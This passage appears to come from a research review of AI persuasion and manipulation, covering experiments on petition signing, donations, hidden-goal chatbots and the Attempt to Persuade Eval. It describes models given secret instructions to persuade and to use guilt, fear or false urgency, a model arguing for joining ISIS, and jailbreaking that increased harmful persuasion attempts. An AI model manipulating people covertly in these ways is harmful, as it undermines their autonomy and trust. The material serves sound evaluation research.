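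The estimated contribution of length was larger, at 4.8 points, but its 95% confidence interval runs from −1.4 to 10.9, so length could explain all of the lead or none of it. Claude wrote about 70 words per question and the humans about 14, which gave Claude far more room for facts, but the statistical model did not include the number of factual claims. Maximizers may therefore have been a proxy for something else about Claude's writing, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge.

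Counting words is also a crude way to measure certainty. "I'm not completely sure" contains the maximizer "completely" but expresses doubt, and "It's B" sounds certain without containing any marker.

A second experiment with another model, DeepSeek v3, weakens the case that maximizers play a large role. DeepSeek used them even more often than Claude, yet overall, quiz takers did not follow its advice significantly more often than they followed the human persuaders' advice in the first experiment. DeepSeek was significantly more persuasive than the humans only when it argued for wrong answers. Maximizers still contributed 1.6 points in the statistical model, but something else about DeepSeek's messages must have offset this.

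In the 2026 contest with expert persuaders, the AI used fewer maximizers, boosters and hedges than the humans did. Adjusting for all three did not reduce its lead, and Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues conclude that these markers do not explain it. They attribute the lead mainly to the number of factual claims.

The two results conflict less than they seem to, because maximizers can be persuasive without explaining an AI's lead. Suppose that every "absolutely" makes a message slightly more persuasive. The word contributes to the AI's lead only if the AI uses it more often than its opponents do. If the AI uses it less often, the AI must lead for some other reason. The contest therefore rules out maximizers as the source of the AI's lead there, but it does not show that they have no effect.

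A stranger's certainty is also a better clue on a quiz question than on a policy question, where people's own values matter too. A quiz question has a right answer, and a partner who says "It's definitely B" may know it, so a quiz taker who has no idea can reasonably give that confidence some weight. Policy conversations were also longer, so people had more arguments to judge and less need to rely on tone.

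The models and their opponents had also changed. The AI persuaders in the contest were mostly newer than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and all had instructions to provide information, which may have led them to use facts in place of emphatic wording. Their opponents included elite debaters and professional canvassers, who may speak more emphatically than online workers in a quiz. Since both studies compare the AI with humans, a change in the humans' wording could reverse the result even if the AI's wording stayed the same. Nobody has separated these explanations.

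Confident wording may also reduce a speaker's later influence if the speaker is wrong. Claude's lead over the human persuaders was about 13 points on the first quiz question and shrank by about one point with each further question, mostly when Claude argued for the wrong answer. After staying at least 80% confident in a right answer that Claude argued against, quiz takers followed its advice 60.5% of the time, down from 72.6%. The same experience with a human partner made almost no difference. Liu and colleagues suggest that people learned to discount the AI, but their data do not show whether its emphatic wording made people discount it more.

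### Who chose the wording

The Harborview experiment randomly assigned who saw emojis and personal references, so the lower persuasiveness of the assistants with only one of these features is evidence of cause and effect, though imprecise. Naveed and Fain, and Cheng and colleagues, also assigned their assistants at random, but they assigned whole personalities. Their experiments show what happens when people talk to a sycophantic assistant, but they don't separate the effects of its agreement, courtesy and choice of facts.

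The persuaders in the quiz and the expert contest chose their own maximizers, boosters and hedges, so the findings about these words come from analysis after the fact. For example, a persuader may write "definitely" more often when the answer is obvious. Some quiz takers also happened to get more questions on which their partner argued for the right answer. They would have followed more of the advice and might have seen more maximizers, even if "definitely" persuaded nobody. The link between trust and persuasion in the Harborview experiment and the comparison of listening-led and fact-led conversations have a similar weakness, because nobody assigned people's trust or the human persuaders' strategies.

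Yazan and colleagues describe a more direct test of hedging, a study of an AI search engine in which first-person expressions of uncertainty reduced people's agreement with its answers and their willingness to trust it. Liu and colleagues found no such association for hedges, but their word list counted both a passing "probably" and an open admission of doubt. Maximizers need the same kind of test. Researchers could randomly assign residents to read otherwise identical messages saying that the lower limit "will absolutely", "will" or "will probably" make their street safer.

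## From changed opinions to actions

A conversation can persuade a resident to support a lower speed limit without getting them to sign the petition for it. Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026) point out in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* that stating an opinion in an anonymous survey usually has no consequences, whereas an action such as donating has a cost. Most experiments on AI persuasion measure only survey answers. Unless the conversations that change opinions most are also the ones that get people to act, much of the evidence on how facts persuade may not apply to actions.

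### Signing a real petition

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, studied 14,779 adults in the United Kingdom. They ran one experiment in September 2025, with 8,000 participants, and another in March 2026, with 9,950. Some people took part in both. Each experiment used eight real petitions from campaigning organisations, on causes such as electoral reform, the welfare of farmed pigs and the protection of trees. The procedure had four steps:

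1. Participants rated their support for a petition and for the organisation behind it on seven-point scales.
2. They talked to a language model for two to ten turns, which took about seven minutes on average. The model had instructions to persuade them to sign and to hide that aim. About a fifth of participants formed a control group and discussed a neutral topic, such as recycling.
3. They rated their support again.
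4. They said whether they wanted to sign. Those who did could go to a separate website, enter their name and email address, agree to receive updates from the organisation and click "Sign this petition".

The researchers counted only people who completed the whole process on the website, not those who just said "yes" in the survey. They also measured several smaller actions.

| Action | Gain over the control group, 2025 | Gain over the control group, 2026 |
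|---|---|---|
| Signing the petition | 12.8 percentage points | 19.7 percentage points |
| Keeping a donation with the organisation when offered another charity | 11.3 percentage points | – |
| Directing a 25p donation to the organisation | – | 6.1 percentage points |
| Share of a personal bonus donated | 4.9 percentage points | – |
| Clicks in a tedious task that earned the organisation 3p each, up to 100 | 2.3 clicks | – |

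The control group had the same chance to sign but had just been talking about something else, so part of these gains may come from seven minutes of attention to the cause, or from a direct request, rather than from any argument. A control group that discussed the petition without any attempt at persuasion would help separate these effects.

Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) used a stricter comparison in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*. Their control group read information cards that favoured one side, while the other participants talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which also argued for one side. Across 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, they report that the model could change behaviour as well as beliefs. They measured behaviour by asking participants to commit to an action or part with money.

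### Eight ways to ask for a signature

In the 2026 petition experiment, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues randomly assigned about 1,000 people to each of eight strategies. The table illustrates the strategies with invented lines from a campaign for the lower speed limit.

| Strategy | Example | Gain in signatures (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Combined: choose freely among the strategies below | Any of the lines below | 23.7 |
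| Implementation intentions: make a concrete plan | "When the page opens, type your name and click 'Sign' before you do anything else." | 21.2 |
| Commitment escalation: move from small agreements to larger ones | "You want children to be safe here. So you'd back a lower limit? Then will you sign for one?" | 20.6 |
| Emotional activation: arouse empathy or outrage | "Picture a girl running after her ball, and a driver who can't stop." | Between 16.2 and 20.6 |
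| Identity labelling: describe the person as someone who acts | "You're the kind of neighbour who stands up for this street." | Between 16.2 and 20.6 |
| Anticipated regret: imagine having done nothing | "How would you feel if someone were hit next month and you hadn't signed?" | Between 16.2 and 20.6 |
| Impact facts: show what one person's action achieves | "The council must debate any petition with 500 names, and this one has 480." | Between 16.2 and 20.6 |
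| Issue facts: give evidence about the problem | "Stopping from 50 takes nearly three times the braking distance of stopping from 30." | 16.2 |

Issue facts, the strategy that had worked best in the earlier political experiments, were again among the best for changing opinions, but they produced the fewest additional signatures. They still increased signing by 16.2 points compared with no persuasion, about two-thirds of the 23.7-point increase from the combined strategy.

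With 1,000 people per strategy, the margin of error on a difference between two strategies is roughly four points either way. The combined strategy's lead over issue facts is therefore probably real, but its 2.5-point lead over making a plan could easily be due to chance.

The strategies varied far more in their effect on opinions. The gain in support for the petition ranged from 0.02 to 0.25 standard deviations, and some strategies did not change opinions significantly, although all of them raised the number of signatures. The models appear to have followed their instructions, because when participants rated how strongly they had experienced each mechanism, such as making a plan or feeling moved, each strategy generally scored highest on the mechanism it was meant to use.

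New strategies explain only part of the rise from 12.8 to 19.7 points between the two experiments. Both experiments used the instruction to give issue facts, and its effect grew from about 12 points in 2025 to 16 in 2026. The newer models or the change of petitions may explain that increase.

### Whether opinions and signatures go together

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues also asked whether the conversations that changed opinions most were the ones that gained the most signatures. The 2025 experiment had 15 conditions, with each of five models instructed to give facts about the issue, give facts about the organisation, or follow one of 200 randomly generated persuasion prompts. Across these conditions, the effect on support for the petition and the effect on signing had a correlation of 0.05. Across the eight strategies in the 2026 experiment, the correlation was 0.18.

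On average, the conversations raised both outcomes, but these correlations mean that the size of a condition's effect on opinion was little help in predicting its effect on signing. The researchers conclude that findings about opinions may generalise poorly to behaviour.

Fifteen and eight conditions are very few for such a strong conclusion. A standard calculation that treats the conditions as independent gives these ranges for the true correlation:

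| Experiment | Conditions | Observed correlation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 15 | 0.05 | −0.47 to 0.55 |
| 2026 | 8 | 0.18 | −0.60 to 0.79 |
| Both combined | 23 | 0.09 | −0.37 to 0.51 |

If the true correlation were 0.5, an experiment with 15 conditions would produce a significant result only about half the time, and one with eight conditions about a quarter of the time. The data therefore rule out a strong correlation between the two effects but not a moderate one. Random error in the measured effects also makes such correlations look weaker than they are, though probably not by much in the 2026 data, where the strategies differed in signatures by more than chance would explain.

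The results on learning are firmer. Participants rated how much new information they had learned from the conversation. Across the 15 conditions of 2025, the average rating correlated at 0.87 with the effect on petition support (confidence interval 0.65 to 0.96) and at −0.15 with the effect on signing (−0.62 to 0.39). The two intervals do not overlap. The 2026 experiment gave almost the same correlations, 0.85 and −0.16, but its eight conditions are too few to separate them as clearly.

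Comparing the instructions directly gives even stronger evidence, because it relies on thousands of randomly assigned people instead of a handful of averages. In 2025, the instruction to give issue facts raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for the random prompts. But signatures rose by about the same amount, 12 points with the facts instruction and 13 with the random prompts.

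By contrast, the earlier review of message pretesting found that attitudes were a good guide to which version of a message changes behaviour most. Its studies covered many kinds of messages, while the petition experiments covered one kind of action and strategies that the researchers chose mostly for their ability to prompt action. A strategy such as making a plan should affect behaviour without changing opinions, so including several such strategies makes a low correlation between the two more likely.

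### Persuading and mobilising

Political scientists distinguish persuading people (changing what they think) from mobilising them (getting them to act on what they already think). The petition conversations seem to have done both, but to different people. Opinions changed mainly among people who had not already supported the petition, while the additional signatures came mainly from existing supporters. The researchers counted people as supporters if they had rated their agreement above 5 out of 7.

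An example with invented numbers shows how this can make opinions and signatures change differently. Suppose a town has 50 residents who favour the lower speed limit and 50 who oppose it. The opponents' support averages 20 on a scale from 0 to 100. Without any conversation, 10 of the supporters and none of the opponents would sign the petition.

| Conversation | Opponents' average support | Change in the town's average support | Signatures |
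|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | – | 10 |
| Facts about braking distances | 40 | +10 points | 10 |
| A plan for signing | 20 | 0 | 25 |

The facts persuade opponents a lot, but they still lean against the limit and have no reason to sign. The plan changes nobody's opinion but brings in 15 more signatures. A campaign that chose its message by measuring opinions would pick the facts, which is wrong for a petition this week. It might be right for a referendum next year, because opponents who have moved halfway could still come to support the limit by then.

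The same division between supporters and non-supporters would explain why issue facts did relatively badly at gaining signatures. A supporter of electoral reform may learn little from another argument for it and may need only a prompt to act. However, the analysis of the two groups was exploratory, so this explanation is promising but not established. Supporters also had less room to move up a seven-point scale, although Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues report a check suggesting that this did not cause the pattern.

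### Facts about what a donation achieves

Facts did much better in the final experiment of the 2026 contest between AI and expert persuaders. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues gave 2,888 people a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. Before deciding, participants chatted by text with Claude Opus 4.6, with a professional canvasser, or, in the control group, with an AI about a non-political topic. The 18 canvassers came from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the same charity between 2016 and 2023. Claude had instructions to use facts about impact, such as what a given donation pays for.

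| Persuader | Increase in the average donation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21.3p | 16.6p to 26.0p |
| Professional canvassers | 6.6p | 1.5p to 11.6p |

The share of people persuaded to give was 6 percentage points higher for the AI than for the canvassers. The AI's donors also gave about 13p more on average.

This result might suggest that the kind of fact matters more than the number of facts. Someone who cares about child poverty can still wonder whether her own pound or signature will make any difference. She can learn this from facts about impact, but not from evidence about child poverty, however plentiful.

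But the donation experiment cannot test this idea, because the AI had only one set of instructions. No version used issue facts or limited the number of facts. The AI also differed from the canvassers in speed, fluency and much else, and the canvassers had to type their appeals. The petition experiment did compare the two kinds of fact. Impact facts gained at most 4.4 points more than issue facts, and that difference could be due to chance. Impact facts may help more with donations, because a charity can say what a pound buys, while nobody knows what one more signature will achieve.

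A proper test would vary both the number and the kind of facts. An AI could give people either three or twelve facts, about either the charitable cause or the effect of a donation, in messages of the same length. If the kind matters more than the number, three facts about the effect of a donation should raise more money than twelve about the cause.

Caffier and colleagues' experiments provide a little evidence that AI can raise donations without giving many facts. Across two experiments, about 1,300 Americans saw short social media posts asking for donations to cancer charities. GPT-4.5 wrote some of the posts and people wrote the others. In the first experiment, both were limited to 280 characters, too few for dozens of claims. The AI's posts still raised slightly more money in both experiments, and readers rated them as more persuasive. However, participants were dividing only a 10-cent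 bonus between themselves and six charities, so a gain for one post could come at the expense of another.

After the Save the Children conversations, participants rated their partner on the seven mechanisms that the single strategies in the petition experiment had targeted. They rated the AI higher than the canvassers on all seven. The largest difference, 15.0 points out of 100, was for helping them make a plan. The difference was 10.3 points for impact facts, the only strategy the AI was instructed to use. The AI may have used other strategies too. But participants also found it more empathetic and enjoyable to talk to, so the ratings may partly reflect a general sense of having been convinced, as Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues acknowledge.

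The comparison with canvassers also shows that opinions and actions don't always diverge. In the same contest, the AI had a larger persuasive effect than canvassers from that firm and raised more money. In Caffier and colleagues' experiments, ratings and donations both favoured the AI. Opinions may therefore be a reasonable guide to which of two very different persuaders will get more people to act, but a poor guide to which of several strategies the same AI should use. This is a guess, since there are only two such comparisons.

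### Cheap actions and paid conversations

Signing an online petition takes a minute and brings some unwanted emails, and the donations came out of money that participants had only just received. The clicking task in the 2025 petition experiment demanded the most effort, and its results give the least support to the idea that AI conversations change behaviour. The average gain of 2.3 clicks was worth about 7p to the organisation, and it was no longer significant when the researchers left out the petition on child poverty. This is only one task, but it gives reason to doubt that a 20-point gain in signatures would carry over to attending a council meeting or driving differently.

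Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues note that the gains in signatures match or exceed those of many other petition experiments, including some with face-to-face canvassing, though those studies vary widely. However, participants were paid to have the conversation, as in the earlier political experiments, while a canvasser first has to get each person's attention. Because all eight strategies gained signatures at similar rates, the researchers suggest that a campaign's main obstacle may be getting people to talk to the AI rather than finding the right technique.

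A signature or donation still counts if the person's enthusiasm later fades, but their willingness to act again may not last. About four and a half months after the Save the Children conversations, participants received another £1 and could again donate any part of it. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on the amount donated.

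## How manipulation by persuasive systems is measured

Signatures and donations show that an AI got people to act, but not how. A resident might sign a petition for a lower speed limit because a chatbot's figures on braking distances convinced her, or because the chatbot made her feel guilty and hid who it was working for. Most people would object to the guilt and the secrecy but not to the figures. Researchers disagree about what makes such influence manipulative, so they measure manipulation in different ways.

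### What counts as manipulation

Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, reviewed earlier definitions and found that they draw on four ideas:

- **Incentive:** training rewards the system for changing what people think or do.
- **Intent:** the system behaves as if it were planning how its influence will serve some objective, rather than influencing people by chance.
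- **Covertness:** people are unaware of how the system is trying to change them.
- **Harm:** the influence leaves people worse off than they would have been without it.

Intent in this sense does not require a conscious purpose. One proposed test is whether a system adapts its behaviour to keep its influence, as a chatbot would if it switched from facts to appeals to guilt whenever the facts stopped working. Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably has to be covert. They call influence "persuasion" if people know about it and agree to it, and "coercion" if people know about it but do not agree.

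*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) classifies the text rather than the system that wrote it. It defines a text as manipulative if it is likely to change people's beliefs, preferences or behaviour by exploiting their biases and mental shortcuts, or by misrepresenting information, in ways that undermine their ability to decide for themselves. Rational persuasion gives people relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. El-Sayed and colleagues note that the two are hard to separate in practice, since a fitness coach, for example, can cite proven health benefits and shame a client about their body in the same conversation.

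They also distinguish process harm, the harm of being manipulated, from outcome harm, the harm that may follow. Honest persuasion can cause outcome harm too. For example, an AI might use good evidence to persuade someone to eat more healthily, and that person might go on to develop an eating disorder.

Later definitions mostly combine these ideas. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering people towards an objective hidden from them. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) defines it as hidden aims together with the exploitation of emotional, social or mental weaknesses. *CogManip* (2026) requires strategic, covert influence that interferes with, overrides or bypasses rational deliberation.

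The definitions differ on cases like the following. Suppose a resident tells a chatbot that a car nearly hit her daughter last month. A banner above the chat states that the chatbot works for the campaign for a lower speed limit and is meant to get her signature. The chatbot replies: "After that near miss, you know how it could have ended. Stopping from 50 takes nearly three times the braking distance of stopping from 30. Could you forgive yourself if you did nothing?"

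| What the definition looks for | Is the message manipulative? |
|---|---|
| A hidden aim | No, because the banner states the aim. |
| A hidden method | Perhaps. She may not notice that the guilt depends on what she said about her daughter. |
| Bypassing reason | Unclear. The braking distance is a good reason, but the final question only adds pressure. |
| Exploiting a weakness | Yes, because it uses her fear for her daughter. |
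| Incentive or intent | Yes, but an honest campaigner also intends to win signatures. |
| Harm | Probably not, if the lower limit makes her daughter safer. |

Without the banner, the aim would be hidden and the first answer would change to yes, even though the message would be identical. Researchers therefore need to know what people had been told, as well as have the transcript, to apply a definition based on hidden aims. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) accepts covertness as a good proxy for manipulation but warns that relying on it can sometimes backfire.

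### Google DeepMind's experiments

Akbulut and colleagues, a team at Google DeepMind, measured both kinds of harm in the same study. They call the success of a system's attempts its efficacy and the frequency of those attempts its propensity. They ran nine experiments, covering public policy, finance and health in the UK, the US and India. Participants gave their view on a scale from 0 to 100, and the researchers randomly assigned about a third of them to each condition:

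- **Cards:** the control group read one-sided information cards.
- **Hidden goal:** participants talked to Gemini 3 Pro for at least five exchanges. It had a secret instruction to promote one side, but also an instruction not to invent misinformation or deceive.
- **Hidden goal and manipulation:** the model also had instructions to use specific manipulative techniques.

In the policy experiments, participants discussed issues such as live facial recognition by the police. Afterwards they could sign a petition and donate part of a bonus to a campaign group. In the finance experiments, they divided an imaginary sum between a stable fund and a risky one, then could ask to see a financial adviser or stake a real bonus on their choice. In the health experiments, they chose between two supplements, one more effective and one with fewer side effects. They could then ask to see a health adviser or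 give up part of their bonus for a trial supply. The researchers had invented the campaign groups, funds and supplements, but participants believed their choices had real consequences.

Akbulut and colleagues counted a view as strengthened if someone who was neutral or already leaned towards the promoted side moved at least half the remaining distance to that end of the scale, so someone at 60 had to reach 80. They counted a view as flipped if it crossed the midpoint to the promoted side. The percentages in the table are calculated from the study's published counts.

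| Outcome | Cards | Hidden goal | Hidden goal and manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: view strengthened | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Policy: view flipped | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: signed petition | 34% | 39% | 40% |
| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance: view strengthened | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Finance: view flipped | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance: asked for adviser | 17% | 19% | 20% |
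| Finance: staked bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health: view strengthened | 58% | 50% | 59% |
| Health: view flipped | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health: asked for adviser | 20% | 21% | 21% |
| Health: paid for trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

In policy and finance, both versions of the model changed views significantly more often than the cards did. They also made people more likely to sign petitions and stake bonuses, but not to donate or request an adviser. In health, neither version significantly changed what people did. The version with only a hidden goal strengthened views less often than the cards, while the version with manipulation instructions reversed them more often.

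Akbulut and colleagues conclude that the model was most effective in finance and least effective in health. But with manipulation instructions, the model strengthened views in 59% of eligible participants in health and only 49% in finance. Finance ranks first because its cards strengthened views in just 17%, compared with 58% for the health cards. The researchers presented the health cards as reviews from focus groups, which may have appealed to people more than the analysts' opinions on the finance cards. The model may also have been worse at discussing health, where participants found it less knowledgeable and more repetitive, perhaps because of its built-in safeguards on medical topics.

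The comparisons between countries have a different limitation, in that they pool all three conditions, including the cards. Participants in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. For example, they were more likely to commit money in the health and policy experiments. These results show that people in India responded differently to the tasks, but not whether the AI's advantage over the cards was larger or smaller there. The researchers' advice to test systems in each country where people will use them is sensible, but these comparisons are weak evidence for it.

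Efficacy does not separate manipulation from honest argument. Someone who moves money into a stable fund after a chat may have responded to pressure or to a good explanation of risk. Akbulut and colleagues therefore call their measure "persuasive efficacy". The outcomes were also not clearly harmful, because deliberately harming participants would be unethical.

### Did more manipulation bring more success?

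To measure propensity, the researchers had a language model read every reply that Gemini wrote in the policy experiments and tag eight techniques:

- appeals to guilt
- appeals to fear
- maligning an out-group
- making people doubt their surroundings, such as the news media
- making people doubt their own perception
- false promises
- pressure to conform
- false urgency or scarcity

At least one technique appeared in 30.3% of replies when the model had instructions to manipulate and in 8.8% when it had only a hidden goal. The difference between whole conversations is smaller than these figures suggest. If every conversation had five replies and the techniques occurred independently, the share of conversations with at least one technique would be

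- 1 − (1 − 0.303)⁵ = 84% with manipulation instructions
- 1 − (1 − 0.088)⁵ = 37% with only a hidden goal

The real shares are probably lower because techniques tend to cluster in the same conversations, but many people in the hidden-goal group must also have encountered at least one.

The model used manipulative techniques over three times as often when instructed to manipulate, but none of the four policy outcomes differed significantly between the two versions. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that attempting more manipulation does not necessarily make it more successful, and that evaluators should measure propensity and efficacy separately.

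The advice is sound, but the data are also consistent with a real benefit from manipulation. Views on policy flipped in 49% of people who used the version with manipulation instructions and 46% of those who used the version without them. With about 500 people in each group, the true difference could be anything from about 3 points in favour of the version without the instructions to 10 points in favour of the version with them. The version with the instructions also did at least as well on all 12 outcomes in the table, and significantly better on three: strengthening views in finance, and both changes of view in health. These outcomes are not independent, because the same people gave their views and made the choices. The tagging covered only policy, so there are no counts of techniques for finance or health, the two subjects where the manipulation instructions made a significant difference.

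The version with only a hidden goal was also an imperfect comparison. Its instructions prohibited deception, so the two versions may have differed in honesty as well as in pressure. Under any definition based on hidden aims, both versions were manipulative, so the experiment compared manipulation that used many of the eight techniques with manipulation that used few.

The researchers also checked whether conversations containing a technique were more successful. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in belief and behaviour. Maligning an out-group and casting doubt on people's surroundings were associated with more change in belief. These correlations do not show what effect the techniques had, because the model may have used fear and guilt when people resisted. The researchers did not correct for the number of correlations they tested, so some may be due to chance.

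Tagging is also unreliable in borderline cases, where it matters most. The tagging model was right in 94.8% of clear cases, as judged by experts on persuasion and manipulation, but on a set rich in borderline cases it agreed with human labels only 57.3% of the time. When experts labelled a small number of the difficult replies, their agreement with the tagging model was 0.15, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and with laypeople it was −0.05. Both figures are so close to chance that they mainly suggest people do not agree on where pressure begins, although Akbulut and colleagues take the higher one as a sign that the model has learned something stable. Random tagging errors would also make any real link between a technique and its success look weaker.

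### Testing whether a model will try

Developers also need to know whether a model will agree to persuade people of something harmful. *It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Attempt to Persuade Eval to test this. The eval counts any text as an attempt if it appears meant to shape, reinforce or change someone's beliefs, attitudes or intended actions, whether or not it works.

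The test uses 600 statements, 100 in each of six categories: harmless facts, harmless opinions, controversial issues, conspiracy theories, undermining human control of AI, and plainly harmful acts. It has three steps:

1. The researchers instruct a model to persuade a user of one of the statements.
2. Another model plays the user, who starts with a belief between 0 and 20 out of 100.
3. A third model reads the conversation and decides whether the persuader's latest message is an attempt. A separate check identifies refusals.

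Many models often tried to persuade the simulated user of harmful things. Jailbreaking, or bypassing a model's safeguards, made these attempts more common. In one conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro argued for joining the terrorist group ISIS by suggesting that peaceful methods might be too weak to end injustice. Courteous wording did not decide whether a reply counted as an attempt. Qwen3 began one reply by expressing understanding of the user's perspective and praising their "moral compass", but the reply did not count because it never defended the harmful statement.

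Tests of whether a model tries to persuade can cover topics that would be too dangerous to test on people. Whether a model tries can also matter more than its skill, as with GPT-5.2, which usually argued against the conspiracy theories it was told to promote. But an attempt isn't necessarily manipulative, since an honest case for a harmless fact also counts. The test also measures whether a model obeys an open request. Kowal and colleagues acknowledge that it would not detect a model that built up trust over time and used it covertly. The models in their examples date from 2025 or earlier, so the results provide little evidence about newer ones.

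### Simulated people

Kowal and colleagues use the simulated user only to keep the conversation going. They do not measure whether its belief changes, because researchers widely dispute that language models can stand in for human thinking. Other tests, such as OpenAI's MakeMePay and MakeMeSay, do measure how a simulated target responds. In MakeMePay, one model tries to get another to donate money, and in MakeMeSay, it tries to get the other to say a particular word. Success in these tests may depend on quirks of the target model, as with the Llama-2 climate sceptic that gave in to friendly messages.

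Simulated people may also change how the persuader behaves. Akbulut and colleagues repeated their policy conversations with a language model in the participant's role, varying how much it knew and how strongly it resisted. With simulated instead of human participants, the share of the persuader's replies containing a manipulative technique rose from 30.3% to 64.5% when it was instructed to manipulate, and from 8.8% to 22.3% when it was given only a hidden goal. The share was 1.9% when it was instructed only to help the simulated person decide.

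The order of the conditions was the same as with real people, but the rates more than doubled. The researchers suspect that simulated participants behave differently from real ones. They add that they could prompt the persuading model more aggressively because no real people were at risk, which might explain some of the increase. Simulated conversations seem useful for comparing instructions or models, but not for estimating how often real users will encounter manipulation.

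### Persuasion in ordinary conversations

In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) asked how often models use persuasive techniques when someone only wants information or advice. They took ten popular posts from each of four Reddit forums, on marketing, simple explanations, politics and mental health, and turned each post into a question. A language model then played the user in one of 15 styles, such as arguing, venting or asking for facts. They tested five models on all 40 questions in every style, with and without instructions to be persuasive, for a total of 6,000 conversations.

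Another model tagged the replies using a list of 40 techniques. Of the 7,657 replies, all written without any instruction to persuade, 7,654 contained at least one technique. The most common were logical appeal (68.9% of replies) and framing (34.3%). In conversations about mental health, encouragement appeared in 53.1% of replies, compared with 19.6% overall. The user's style made much less difference than the topic.

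The near-universal figure is less alarming than it sounds because the list of techniques is very broad. Anyone who explains why the sky is blue gives reasons, and reasons count as a logical appeal. Under El-Sayed and colleagues' definition, most of what is tagged would be rational persuasion or plain explanation. Poungpeth and colleagues caution that a message tagged with a technique is not necessarily persuasive. Because nearly every reply scores positive, the measure also cannot be used to distinguish a neutral assistant from one with a hidden agenda.

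The researchers compared the models' replies with 372 of the most popular human comments on the same posts, and 63.4% of those comments contained a technique. People appealed to logic in only 22.6% of comments and relied more on negative emotions and personal testimony. They gave compliments about as often as the models did. But the comparison does not adjust for length, and the models' long replies had more room for techniques.

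The effect of asking the models to persuade is more informative, because the same models answered the same questions with and without that request. Logical appeals rose by about 8 percentage points and framing by about 18. Invitations to reflect fell by about 18 points, to 3.7% of replies. Models told to persuade apparently rarely encourage people to think the question through. This drop could be a better warning sign of manipulation than any technique on the list, since rational persuasion is supposed to allow for reflection. That would need testing with real users, and with models that persuade because of their training rather than an instruction.

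### One conversation, four measurements

Accuracy audits, which check each claim in a conversation, are another way to look for manipulation, and they are well suited to catching made-up claims. Noels and colleagues describe an experiment in which a model told to make up plausible statistics and tailor its arguments to the reader changed more opinions than ordinary human arguments did. An audit would flag the statistics even if readers did not notice that they were made up.

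An invented conversation shows what an audit and three other measurements would detect. In it, a chatbot calls itself the town's information assistant but has secret orders to win support for a lower speed limit. A resident objects that the change would slow her drive to work, and the chatbot sends her two replies.

The first message contains facts: "Injuries on Mill Road fell by half after the council lowered its limit. A council engineer backs the change. Driving 600 metres takes only half a minute longer. Stopping from 50 takes six times the braking distance of stopping from 30."

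The second contains praise and pressure: "What a thoughtful way to look at it! Could you live with yourself if a child were hit next month?"

Only the claim about braking distance is false. But injuries on Mill Road fell from two to one, which could easily be chance. Four other council engineers oppose the change. The resident drives three kilometres through the area, so she would lose nearly two and a half minutes.

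Suppose researchers randomly assign residents to receive both replies, only one, or a chat about pets. In the table, the tags and false claims are based on the wording, while the opinions and feelings are invented.

| Measurement | Both replies | Facts only | Praise and pressure only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasive effect | 9 points | 8 points | 1 point |
| Replies with one of DeepMind's eight techniques | 1 of 2 | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
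| False claims | 1 of 4 | 1 of 4 | No claims to check |
| Residents' sense of being manipulated, from 1 to 7 | 3.5 | 2 | 5 |

The tags miss the facts reply, which did most of the persuading, because DeepMind's list contains social and emotional techniques and that reply uses none of them. A broader list would help. El-Sayed and colleagues include cherry-picking and false authority among the ways AI can persuade, and *CogManip* has a whole category for manipulating information. But a tagging model that sees only the transcript cannot detect selective evidence, because the transcript does not show what the chatbot left out, in this case the other four engineers.

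An audit finds one false claim in the facts reply. If the chatbot corrected "six times" to "nearly three times", the share of false claims would fall to zero, but the paltering about Mill Road, the engineers and her own journey would remain. The audit records nothing in the second reply, because neither the praise nor the question about the child is a checkable claim.

The eight tags don't cover praise either. El-Sayed and colleagues list praise and politeness among the ways to build rapport. Adding praise to a list of manipulative techniques would catch flattery, but it would also flag an assistant that sincerely thanks people for a good question.

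The persuasive effect measures the combined influence of everything in the conversation, but not whether that influence was legitimate. An honest assistant that gave the resident balanced and relevant facts might also move her by 8 points. The size of the effect therefore neither proves that a campaign used manipulation nor rules it out.

People's own impressions are a poor substitute for the other measurements. Carroll and colleagues warn that people may misunderstand how a system works, and that asking whether it influenced them may prompt them to answer yes. DeepMind's study suggests that people notice little. In its policy experiments, participants rated from 1 to 5 whether the chatbot had given them a balanced and objective perspective. Both versions of the chatbot had secret instructions to argue for one side, but their average ratings were above the midpoint, at 3.7 for the version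 with only a hidden goal and 3.5 for the version with manipulation instructions.

Testing what residents believe afterwards would catch more of the half-truths. Researchers could ask how many injuries there had been on Mill Road, how many engineers supported the change, and how much longer the drive to work would take. If people who had talked to the chatbot gave less accurate answers than the control group, the chatbot would have misled them, whether or not its individual claims were true. The test would still miss appeals to guilt, which can influence people without giving them false beliefs, so researchers would also need to tag the techniques used.

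### How developers and regulators use these measures

In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, which sets out which model capabilities call for extra safeguards. A model reaches the level for manipulation if people could misuse it to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, with severe harm as a likely result. The manipulation results that the company published for Gemini 3 Pro are based on Akbulut and colleagues' methods.

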